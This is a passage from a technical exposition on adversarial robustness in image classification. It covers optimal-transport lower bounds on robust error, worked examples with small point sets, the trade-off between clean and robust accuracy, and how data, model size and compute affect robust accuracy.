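For other regions, whether two inputs collide depends on the region's shape. In the loan example, the adversary could not change an applicant's age, and its budget of 4 was just enough to change income by $5,000. Suppose two applicants aged 40, each with three bank accounts, earn $50,000 and $60,000, and only the second will repay. The adversary can move both incomes to $55,000, so the applicants collide. If the second applicant were 41, they would not collide at any budget. With a fairness cost that makes changes to age free, two people who differ only in age collide at any budget. Combining several regions adds collisions, because one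 image may reach the shared input by an ℓ1 change and the other by an ℓ∞ change.

### A transport cost between two classes

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this fact into an exact formula for two equally common classes. They set the cost of pairing an input from one class with an input from the other at 0 if the two collide and 1 if they don't. Let D be the lowest average cost of any coupling between the two classes. Then

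lowest robust error = ½ (1 − D).

The covariate-shift cost still forbids the adversary from moving mass between classes, so no label changes. The coupling only shows which examples the adversary can make look alike.

The first half of the proof bounds the error from below. Under the best coupling, a share 1 − D of the pairs collide. The adversary moves both members of each colliding pair to an input they can both reach, where the classifier gets at least one of them wrong, so the error is at least ½(1 − D). The second half uses duality to show that some classifier achieves this bound.

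The formula holds for regions of any shape, provided they are closed and don't change too abruptly from one x to the next. It covers all measurable classifiers, so for a narrower family, such as neural networks of a given size, it gives a lower bound on the error. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, a linear classifier attains the bound.

Pydi and Jog, in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, prove the formula more simply for balls. They use a theorem by Volker Strassen that gives D as

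D = sup over closed sets S of { P_B(S) − P_A(S^2ε) },

where P_B(S) is the share of class B inside S, and P_A(S^2ε) is the share of class A within distance 2ε of S. The class B inputs in S can collide only with class A inputs in that wider set. If there are too few of these, some of the mass in S must go into pairs that don't collide. When ε = 0, the formula gives the lowest error without an attack.

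Pydi and Jog note that the same lower bound holds for an adversary that can change each class's distribution by up to ε in Wasserstein distance W_p, because this adversary is at least as strong as the per-point adversary.

### Six points as a matching problem

With finite data, finding the best coupling becomes a matching problem. Suppose class A has points at 0, 1 and 5, class B has points at 2, 3 and 9, and each point holds a sixth of the mass. We draw a line between every two points of different classes that collide, then choose as many lines as possible with no two sharing an endpoint. Each chosen line forces a separate error.

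With ε = 0.6, points collide at distances of up to 1.2. Only 1 and 2 collide, so the lowest robust error is 1/6. With ε = 1, the limit is 2 and four pairs collide: 0 and 2, 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 5 and 3. Each of these pairs includes 2 or 3, so at most two of them are disjoint, for example 0 with 2 and 1 with 3. The lowest robust error is therefore 2/6 = 1/3.

The König–Egerváry theorem guarantees that some classifier reaches this figure. It states that the largest number of disjoint lines equals the smallest number of points that together touch every line. Here the points 2 and 3 touch all four lines, so there are no collisions among the other four points. A classifier that accepts errors on 2 and 3 can therefore get the other four right. One such classifier answers A below 7 and B above it.

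| Budget ε | Colliding pairs | Most disjoint pairs | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to just under 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 1 to just under 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 1.5 to just under 2 | 6 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1/2 |

At ε = 2, the adversary can pair 0 with 2, 1 with 3 and 5 with 9, and no classifier beats guessing. Pydi and Jog prove that this happens exactly when the distance W_∞ between the two classes is at most 2ε. Here W_∞ is the distance from 5 to 9, which is 4 and equals 2ε. They also derive a simpler lower bound on the error, ½(1 − (W_p/(2ε))^p), from the other Wasserstein distances, but consider such bounds often too loose to be practical. For the six points at ε = 2, W_1 gives a bound of 1/6 and W_2 gives 1/4, while the true minimum error is 1/2.

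### Threes and sevens

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for MNIST, CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST. From each dataset they took 2,000 training images of class 3 and 2,000 of class 7. These classes are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR10. For each dataset, they measured the distance between all 4 million pairs of images from opposite classes, marked pairs at most 2ε apart as collisions, and found the largest matching with a standard algorithm.

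For comparison, they trained networks adversarially and attacked them on the same data. Without an attack, the networks were 99.9% accurate on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tasks and 97% accurate on the CIFAR10 task. Under ℓ2 attacks, their error exceeded the lower bound, and the gap widened as the budget grew, especially on CIFAR10. Training no longer converged beyond a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR10. As with any measured robust accuracy, a stronger attack might widen the gap.

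Collisions seem a poor explanation for the difficulty on CIFAR10. Raising the error to 50% takes a much larger ℓ2 budget there than on the other two datasets, so by this measure its classes are farther apart. Yet training broke down at the smallest budget. Bhagoji and colleagues suspect that a large share of the altered images at such budgets lies close to the boundary between the classes, which makes the problem very hard to learn.

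With ℓ∞ attacks, the lower bound on robust error was almost always 0. Two images collide under an ℓ∞ budget of ε only if no pixel differs by more than 2ε. A single pixel that is black in one image and white in the other prevents a collision until ε reaches 0.5. At ε = 0.5, the adversary can turn every image the same shade of grey, and the lowest robust error is 50%. The usual CIFAR10 budget of 8/255 is far smaller, so collisions among the sampled images don't explain why networks perform so poorly at that budget.

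### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the adversary can move three or more examples to the same input. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023) worked out the theory for this case, and García Trillos and colleagues used it to develop algorithms.

One version of the theory looks at where the mass ends up. At each location, a classifier does best by naming the class with the most mass there. Its accuracy is then the sum of these largest amounts over all locations, and the adversary arranges the classes to make this sum as small as possible. It therefore minimises

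λ(X) + Σ_i C(μ_i, ν_i), subject to λ ≥ ν_i for every class i.

As before, μ_i and ν_i are the original and altered mass of class i, and C is the transport cost between them, here with the 0–∞ cost. The mass λ, whose total is λ(X), must be at least as large as every ν_i at every location. The lowest robust error is 1 minus the smallest λ(X) the adversary can achieve. For the six points with ε = 1, the adversary can merge 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, which leaves four locations with λ = 1/6 at each. This gives λ(X) = 2/3, so the error is again 1/3. Mathematicians call this a generalised barycentre problem, because λ acts as a kind of common centre for several distributions.

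In the multimarginal version, which couples several distributions at once, the adversary assigns weights to groups of examples. Each group contains at most one example from each class, and the adversary can move all its members to the same input. The weights of all groups containing a given example must add up to that example's mass. The smallest possible total weight is the best robust accuracy. For finite data, this is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

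Suppose each of three classes has one example, placed at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2. With ε = 1 and straight-line distance, the adversary can move any two examples to the midpoint of the side between them, but it can't bring all three together. Merging one pair and leaving the third example alone gives an accuracy of 2/3. The adversary does better by giving each of the three pairs a weight of 1/6, so that half of each example's mass goes to each neighbouring midpoint. The total weight, and therefore the accuracy, is then 1/2.

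The best classifier in this example also randomises, giving each of the two competing classes a probability of ½ at each midpoint. If it had to commit to one answer at each midpoint, at most one of the three examples would be safe from attack, so the robust accuracy would be at most 1/3. With only two classes, there is an optimal classifier that never randomises.

Ten classes of 100 images already give 10^20 possible groups with one image from each class. García Trillos and colleagues build up groups one member at a time and discard any whose members can't meet. They also cap the group size at two or three. The cap restricts the adversary, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the error, though sometimes a looser one. If ε rises to 1.16 in the triangle, all three corners can meet at the centre and the lowest robust error is 2/3, but a cap of two still gives a bound of 1/2.

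The bounds for MNIST and CIFAR10 used 100 images from each of the ten classes. Raising the cap from two to three made almost no difference while the bound on the error stayed below about 0.3. In the same range, a test on four classes of 50 images each found that the cap of two matched the exact value from the full problem in almost every case. At larger budgets the bounds began to differ, especially for ℓ∞, and the linear program could become too slow. An approximate method based on Sinkhorn's algorithm was faster, but its bounds were somewhat lower.

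These bounds can help one choose ε before an expensive training run. García Trillos and colleagues regard a lowest possible robust error of 20% as already extremely large, and as a sign that one should train with a smaller ε.

### Bounds for cross-entropy

Most networks are trained on the cross-entropy loss, −log v, where v is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. García Trillos and García Trillos extended the bounds to this loss and several others. Under the 0–∞ cost, their result is simple when stated in terms of the classifier.

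Each example has a guarantee ψ, the lowest probability the classifier gives its correct class anywhere the adversary can move it. If the adversary can move several examples of different classes to the same input, their guarantees can't add up to more than 1, because the classifier's probabilities at that input add up to 1. Subject to this limit, minimising the average of 1 − ψ gives the lowest robust error, and minimising the average of −log ψ gives the lowest robust cross-entropy.

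For the six points with ε = 1, the lowest robust error requires a guarantee of 0 for the points 2 and 3 and 1 for the others, which makes the cross-entropy infinite. The best choice for cross-entropy has an average loss of 0.56, with a guarantee of 0.6 for the points 0, 1 and 5, 0.4 for 2 and 3, and 1 for 9, which collides with no other point. Since −log v is at least 1 − v, the lowest robust error of 1/3 is also a lower bound on the cross-entropy, but a looser one.

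García Trillos and García Trillos compared the bounds on the MNIST digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, with 50 images of each. The bounds rose with the budget, and cross-entropy gave higher ones than counting errors. For large ℓ∞ budgets, their solver did not finish the cross-entropy problem within the allowed number of steps. They therefore suggest intermediate losses of the form

(1 − v^(1−α)) / (1 − α),

which equals 1 − v at α = 0 and approaches −log v as α approaches 1. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound for cross-entropy, and α = 0.75 gave a tighter one than counting errors.

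### How a tiny move can halve the error

Kim and Kwon use three points to show how unstable the lowest robust error can be under the 0–∞ cost. The points lie at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Each belongs to a different class and has a third of the mass. Under the ℓ1 distance with ε = 1, the adversary can move all three to (0, 0), where a classifier can do no better than guess among the three classes, so the lowest robust error is 2/3.

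If the third example shifts slightly to the left, to (−1 − 1/n, 0), it can no longer meet either of the others, however large n is. The adversary can then confuse only the first two, and the lowest robust error drops to 1/3. The best classifier also changes abruptly. The probability it must give the third class at (0, 0) falls from 1/3 to 0.

Exact ties like this are unlikely in real data. But for any finite dataset, the lowest robust error changes in steps as ε grows, as it does for the six points. When ε is near a step, a small change in the data can affect that error.

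A smoother cost removes the jump. Take two examples of different classes, each with half the mass, at a distance s from each other. Suppose the feature cost is (d/ε)² and, as in Kim and Kwon's model, the adversary maximises the error minus the transport cost. Merging the examples at their midpoint raises the error by ½ and has a transport cost of (s/2ε)². The lowest robust risk, which is the error minus this cost, is therefore

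max(0, ½ − (s/2ε)²).

With ε = 1, this is 0.25 at a distance of 1 and 0.245 at a distance of 1.01. Under the 0–∞ cost, it would be ½ at every distance up to 2 and 0 beyond that.

Kim and Kwon prove stability for a broad class of smooth costs. Their proof uses potentials, which are numbers that, like the guarantees ψ, measure how much each example contributes to 1 minus the risk. A smooth cost limits how fast the potentials can change as x moves, so a small change in the data can change the risk only slightly.

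### Variation between samples

This stability makes central limit theorems possible. Such theorems describe how a number computed from a random sample varies from one sample to the next. Kim and Kwon first prove one for the lowest robust risk computed from n examples. For large n, this risk is roughly normally distributed around its average over all samples of that size, with a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the potentials across the population. If σ were 0.4, the risk computed from 4,000 examples would have a standard deviation of about 0.006.

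The theorem requires unique potentials, since otherwise σ could have several values. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes that have densities and connected supports, as long as the best attack leaves some mass unmerged. The support is roughly the set of inputs where a class can occur. The theorem doesn't cover the 0–∞ cost, so it gives no error bars for the experiments with threes and sevens.

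It also leaves a possible bias, because the average over samples may differ from the population risk. A second theorem describes variation around the population risk itself, but only after smoothing, which amounts to adding random noise to the features in both the sample and the population.

### More features need more examples

Kim and Kwon also bound the population risk of the best robust classifier for a sample. For smooth costs, this risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most a constant times the W_1 distance between the sample and the population. Changing a label has a cost of 1 in this distance, so it stays finite even when the sample's class proportions differ slightly from the population's.

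The average W_1 distance shrinks as the sample grows, but more slowly when there are more features. With one feature, the bound on the excess risk shrinks like n^(−1/2). With two, it shrinks almost as fast, and with d ≥ 3 features it shrinks like n^(−1/d). The table shows how many times larger the sample must be to halve the bound.

| Number of features | Increase in sample size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times |
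| 3 | 8 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times |
| 784 (an MNIST image) | about 10^236 times |

The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing for images if every pixel counts as a separate dimension. Kim and Kwon have a second version for bounded data that uses the dimension of the data themselves instead of the number of features. This version helps if the images occupy a much lower-dimensional part of the space of all possible pixel values. Both versions are upper limits, so the real excess risk may shrink faster.

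### From a sample to the population

The lowest robust error computed exactly on a sample is a lower bound for every classifier on those examples. On average, it underestimates the lowest robust error possible on the population, because the best classifier for a sample can fit chance patterns in that sample.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that two equally common classes have the same continuous distribution. No classifier can beat guessing on new examples, even without an attack. But in a finite sample no two points coincide, so the computed error at ε = 0 is 0. Even with a positive budget, a small sample may contain few collisions where a larger one would contain many. The zero bounds for ℓ∞ attacks therefore don't prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists for all cats and horses. The classifier that attains the bound on a sample is also unspecified outside the perturbation regions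 of the sampled images.

A high computed error is more informative. Replacing one of n examples changes the lowest robust error by at most 1/n, even under the 0–∞ cost, so McDiarmid's inequality limits how far the computed error is likely to rise above its average. With 4,000 independent examples, the population's lowest robust error is, with 95% confidence, at most about 0.02 below the computed one, regardless of the number of features. These errors are measured against the original labels, and some collisions may occur because the region is large enough for the true class to change.

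## How does the size of the region affect accuracy?

A larger perturbation region can never raise the best possible robust accuracy, because the adversary can still make every perturbation it could before. Clean accuracy is measured on unperturbed inputs, so the size of the region affects it only by changing which classifier training produces.

### Two features and an exact answer

Bhagoji and colleagues calculate both effects exactly for a simple kind of data. Two equally common classes, + and −, have normal distributions with means μ and −μ. Within each class, the features are independent and have variance 1. The adversary can change every feature by up to ε (an ℓ∞ budget of ε).

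No classifier does better here than the best linear one, which computes a score wᵀx and answers + when the score is positive. Its clean error is Q(wᵀμ / ‖w‖₂), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. As with any linear model, the worst ℓ∞ attack moves the score towards the wrong class by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the error becomes

Q( (wᵀμ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂ ).

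Without an adversary, the best weight for feature i is its mean, μ_i. With an adversary, if all the means are positive, the best weight is μ_i − ε, or 0 if μ_i is no larger than ε. When μ_i is no larger than ε, the adversary can move the feature's mean to 0 in both classes, so the feature no longer helps tell them apart.

Suppose μ = (2, 0.5) and ε = 0.5. The best rule for clean inputs uses both features and errs on 2.0% of clean inputs and 7.3% of attacked ones. The best robust rule ignores the weak feature and errs on 2.3% of clean inputs and 6.7% of attacked ones.

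| ε | Best clean rule, attacked | Best robust rule, attacked | Best robust rule, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% + 3.9% = 19.8% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 30.9% + 9.5% = 40.4% | 30.9% | 2.3% |

In the last two rows, the first column splits the error into the part that no rule can avoid and the part that comes from relying on the weak feature. Most of the damage at large budgets is unavoidable. The loss in clean accuracy from robustness stays at 0.3 percentage points because, once the rule has dropped the weak feature, it has no other feature to drop until ε reaches 2, where the adversary can erase the strong feature too. At ε = 0.25, the best weights change only a little, to (1.75, 0.25), and the loss in clean accuracy is negligible.

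An ℓ2 adversary creates no trade-off on the same data. It moves the score by ε‖w‖₂, so the error under attack is Q(wᵀμ / ‖w‖₂ − ε). The subtracted term ε is the same for every w, so the weights that are best for clean inputs stay best at every budget. With ε = 0.5, the rule that uses both features has an error of 5.9% under attack, the lowest possible, and its clean error is still 2.0%. If some features vary more than others, an ellipsoid that lets the adversary move each feature in proportion to its spread avoids the trade-off. The trade-off in this model comes from a mismatch between the shape of the region and the shape of the data.

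### Is the trade-off inherent?

The loss of clean accuracy can be much larger when there are many weak features. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues prove this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) for data with one strong feature and many weak ones. For example, the labels could be −1 and +1, with a strong feature that equals the correct label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and 10,000 weak features, each with variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label.

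A classifier that adds up the weak features is right 99.9% of the time, because each feature carries a little information about the label. But an ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and then the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, since a change of 0.06 cannot turn 1 into −1.

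No classifier achieves both the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy. If the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%. The attack gives the weak features the distribution they normally have in the other class, so a classifier that relies on them for clean inputs makes errors on attacked ones. More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

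*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for models that infer a new classification task from examples in their input. Adversarial pretraining gives these models the best possible robust accuracy, but can lower their clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

Photographs may not behave like these artificial distributions. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between classes in common image datasets and found them to be more than twice the usual budget. In CIFAR10, the closest two training images from different classes are about 0.21 apart in ℓ∞ distance. With a budget of 8/255, an adversary could turn both into the same input only if they were within 0.063 of each other.

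When any two originals from different classes are more than 2ε apart, no altered image could have come from both classes, and a classifier that picks the class of the nearest original labels every altered copy correctly. But this classifier requires having the originals in advance. For a new photograph, the nearest known image, measured pixel by pixel, may well belong to a different class.

Separation in a sample also doesn't rule out an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In the example with 10,000 weak features, two inputs from opposite classes almost always differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, but a collision requires every difference to be at most 0.12. A large sample from that distribution would therefore look perfectly separated, even though no classifier can be both 99% accurate and robust on the population.

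Raghunathan and colleagues argued in 2020 that having too few training examples also explains part of the lost accuracy. Even if one classifier is best for both clean and attacked inputs, a limited sample may not be enough to find it, and fitting altered copies of the examples can lead training away from it.

These claims are compatible. Some distributions have a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy that no amount of data can remove. The distances between images suggest but don't prove that photographs may not be among them. In either case, training on a finite sample can reduce clean accuracy. If limited data cause much of the loss for images, more data should raise both clean and robust accuracy.

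### Weighing clean accuracy against robustness

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right until the adversary moves them across its decision boundary. In the two-feature example with ε = 0.5, the best clean rule has 2.0% clean error and 5.3% boundary error, for a robust error of 7.3%. The best robust rule has 2.3% clean error and 4.4% boundary error, for a robust error of 6.7%. Its clean error is 0.3 points higher, but its boundary error is 0.9 points lower.

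Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. In its usual form, it minimises

E[ L(θ; x, y) + β · max over x′ in U(x) of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) ],

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network predicts at x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such lists. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalises predictions that change within the perturbation region, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. It compares the network's predictions with each other and doesn't use the label y at all. A larger β puts more weight on stability.

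In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained the same vision transformer on CIFAR10 with five values of β and measured its robust accuracy against AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A vision transformer is a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate.

| | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 | β = 6 |
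|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| Robust accuracy | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

Raising β from 2 to 3 lowers clean accuracy by 0.9 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.1, which may be due to chance. Beyond 3, both accuracies fall, so a loss of clean accuracy sometimes reflects poor training settings rather than a gain in robustness. The best β also varies between networks. Earlier work found β = 5 best for WideResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks.

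### Accuracy at different budgets

One way to measure the effect of ε is to train a network once and attack it with different values of ε. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) did this in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, with a CIFAR10 network trained at ε = 8/255 and an ImageNet network trained at ε = 4/255.

| Dataset | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
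| CIFAR10 | 95.1% | 91.7% | – | 72.0% |
| ImageNet | 76.3% | 67.5% | 56.4% | – |

On CIFAR10, accuracy falls by an average of 1.7 points for each additional 1/255 of budget up to 2/255, and by 3.3 points per 1/255 between 2/255 and 8/255. Accuracy on ImageNet also falls faster as the budget grows, with the rate rising from 4.4 to 5.5 points per 1/255. A robust accuracy means little without its budget, since the same CIFAR10 network could be described as 92% or 72% robust.

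One can also measure the effect of the region's size by training a new network for each budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods at four increasing ℓ∞ budgets, using the same small architecture throughout. With a ten-step attack during training, accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR10 fell from 47.0% at the smallest budget to 33.3%, 22.3% and 11.5% at the larger ones. On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, it fell from 23.8% to 15.6%, 10.9% and 4.1%.

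A large budget can also make training fail. A method that saved compute by using a one-step attack nearly matched the ten-step method on CIFAR100 at the three smaller budgets, but scored 0.0% at the largest. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, happens when a network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but not stronger ones. A sudden drop in accuracy as ε grows may therefore reflect the training method more than any limit on what a classifier could achieve.

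At very small budgets, adversarial training can improve accuracy on clean inputs. *RobustART* (2021) reports that training with ε = 0.5/255 raised the clean accuracy of transformers and MLP-Mixers, which also work on image patches, but lowered that of convolutional networks. This may be because transformers overfit easily and the slightly altered images act as extra training data. The benefit may disappear when training already uses many other alterations, such as blending images together, because the combined examples can become too hard to fit.

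Adversarial training at the usual perturbation budgets normally lowers clean accuracy. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, trained three sizes of the same ImageNet transformer with and without an adversary. The models trained without one reached 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7% clean accuracy, and adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

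In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) made a broader comparison using the 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench. The table covers those for which Bunzel found the published clean accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Networks compared | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
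| CIFAR100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |

The same ℓ∞ budget lowers clean accuracy almost twice as much on CIFAR100 as on CIFAR10, so ε alone doesn't determine the size of the drop. These comparisons are less controlled than they would be if one trained both versions oneself, because the ordinary networks' accuracies come from different publications and training recipes, and some of the robust networks had extra data. These differences could explain why one robust ImageNet network scored 0.39 points higher on clean images than its ordinary counterpart.

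### The best networks as of late 2026

The highest published robust accuracies all come from networks trained on far more images, or with far more computation, than networks from a few years ago. For CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, the table gives the top network on RobustBench, as Bunzel recorded it in July 2026, and the largest transformer of Wu and colleagues. The transformer has nearly the same robust accuracy and better clean accuracy. All figures are for AutoAttack with ℓ∞ budgets.

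| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | RobustBench leader | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | Large transformer | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR100, 8/255 | RobustBench leader | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR100, 8/255 | Large transformer | 82.5% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | RobustBench leader | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Giant transformer | 83.9% | 71.0% |

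The giant ImageNet transformer comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) and was missing from the leaderboard that Bunzel used. Robust accuracy on CIFAR10 at the same budget has risen by about 30 points since Mądry and colleagues trained their network in 2017, even though it is now measured with AutoAttack, which is stronger than the attack they used. Clean accuracy has also risen.

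Progress on CIFAR10 has slowed. The RobustBench leader and the newest network on the whole leaderboard both date from 2024. Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR10 network, from February 2026, has a robust accuracy of 72.0%, although it is smaller than the record holders.

### What extra data contribute

CIFAR10 has only 50,000 training images, and much of the recent progress came from adding synthetic ones. Researchers train a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, and use it to produce millions of labelled images. Wu and colleagues tested how much this helps by training the same transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic images, for the same number of passes each time.

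When trained on real images only, the classifier had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy against a forty-step attack. When 90% of the training images were synthetic, drawn from a pool of 50 million, the figures were 94.4% and 73.8%. Both accuracies rose by about 17 points, which fits the view that finite data cause much of the accuracy loss. The diffusion model that generated the synthetic images was trained only on CIFAR10, so the gain required no new photographs.

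Huang and colleagues also add a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal representation of an attacked image towards the diffusion model's representation of the original image. The table shows the effect on CIFAR10 with different amounts of synthetic data.

| Synthetic images | Clean, without → with | Robust, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% → 89.2% | 55.3% → 57.7% |
| 1 million | 91.1% → 92.3% | 63.4% → 64.1% |
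| 20 million | 92.4% → 93.2% | 67.3% → 67.9% |
| 50 million | 94.4% → 95.1% | 71.3% → 72.0% |

In every row, the extra term raises both the clean and the robust accuracy of the same network, and it helps most when there are no synthetic images. The differences between rows don't measure the effect of the data alone, because the networks and the length of training also change.

### Model size and compute

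Larger networks and longer training also help, especially together. With 50 million synthetic images, the smaller CIFAR10 transformer of Wu and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 71.3% after 2,000 passes and 72.5% after 6,000. The larger one reached 72.2% after 2,000 and 75.0% after 10,000. Clean accuracy also rose each time.

On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues varied the network size, the number of training images and the length of training. Robust accuracy is measured under a twenty-step attack with a budget of 4/255, and compute is relative to the first row.

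| Network | Training images | Compute | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.3 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | 1.3 million | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | 1.3 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | 13 million | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | 13 million, longer training | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Huge | 13 million, longer training | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Large | 400 million | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
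| Huge | 1.3 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Going from the large to the huge network adds only 0.2 points of robust accuracy with 1.3 million images, but 2.2 points with 13 million. Giving the large network ten times as many different images adds 1.4 points, even with the same amount of training. The biggest datasets pair web images with captions instead of class labels. The network learns to match each altered image to its original caption, so the adversary still changes only the input.

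Training on this scale was feasible because most of it used small images and an attack of one or two steps. A short final stage used full-sized images and a three-step attack. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-sized images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

The giant network in the table of best results has about a billion parameters and used roughly 12 times the compute of the previous record holder. Although it was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, it also scored 70.4% against ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% against ℓ1 attacks, compared with 56.2% and 33.8% for the best earlier ℓ∞-trained networks. Scale therefore also improved robustness outside the training region.

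Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how far scaling could go on CIFAR10. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, then fitted formulas to the results. For perfect synthetic data, one of these formulas is

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and E remains. Lower-quality images raise the remaining loss and change the benefit of adding more of them.

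According to the formulas, earlier networks were too large and had been trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a network with 79 million parameters that reached 71.6% robust accuracy. An earlier network with 267 million parameters had reached 70.7% with the same training compute. Their best network, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy.

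They also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, partly because some attacked images no longer match their labels. Approaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. The prediction extrapolates far beyond the data from one family of networks, so the exact ceiling is uncertain. Better training methods or architectures could reduce the computation needed.

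Robust networks still have lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary ones. Bunzel reports top ordinary accuracies of 99.5% on CIFAR10, 3.7 points above the large robust transformer, and 91.0% on ImageNet, 7.1 points above the giant robust transformer. These gaps reflect differences in architecture and data as well as the effect of robust training. Isolating that effect at this scale would require training the same giant network on the same billion images without an adversary.

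## When is the fixed label wrong?

The fixed label is wrong when an input moves so far that its correct class changes. The covariate-shift cost is infinite for any change to the recorded label y, but it lets the adversary move x to a point where y is no longer correct. Adversarial training then penalises the classifier for predicting the correct class there. A finite label cost κ doesn't solve this problem, because it models labels recorded wrongly before the attack, whereas here the label was correct until the attack moved the input.

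In the four-point example, −2 and −1 belong to class − and 1 and 2 to class +. Suppose the true boundary is at −0.5, which the data can't rule out because no example lies between −1 and 1. With a per-point budget of 0.9, the adversary can move the point at −1 to −0.1, where the true class is +. A classifier with its boundary at 0 predicts − there, which matches the original label, so its robust accuracy is 100%. A classifier with the correct boundary predicts +, which counts as an error, so its robust accuracy is 75%. The usual measure therefore gives the higher score to the first classifier, even though it misclassifies every input between −0.5 and 0.

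### What counts as a successful attack

Whether the correct classifier is at fault depends on the definition of an attack. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three common definitions, and *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) proposes a fourth. In the table, f(x) is the classifier's answer and t(x) is the true class. The last two columns give the share of the four points that the adversary can attack successfully with a budget of 0.9.

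| Definition | An attack succeeds if | Boundary at −0.5 (correct) | Boundary at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | 25% | 0% |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ t(x) | 25% | 0% |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ t(x′) | 0% | 25% |
| True class unchanged | f(x) = t(x) = t(x′) ≠ f(x′) | 0% | 0% |

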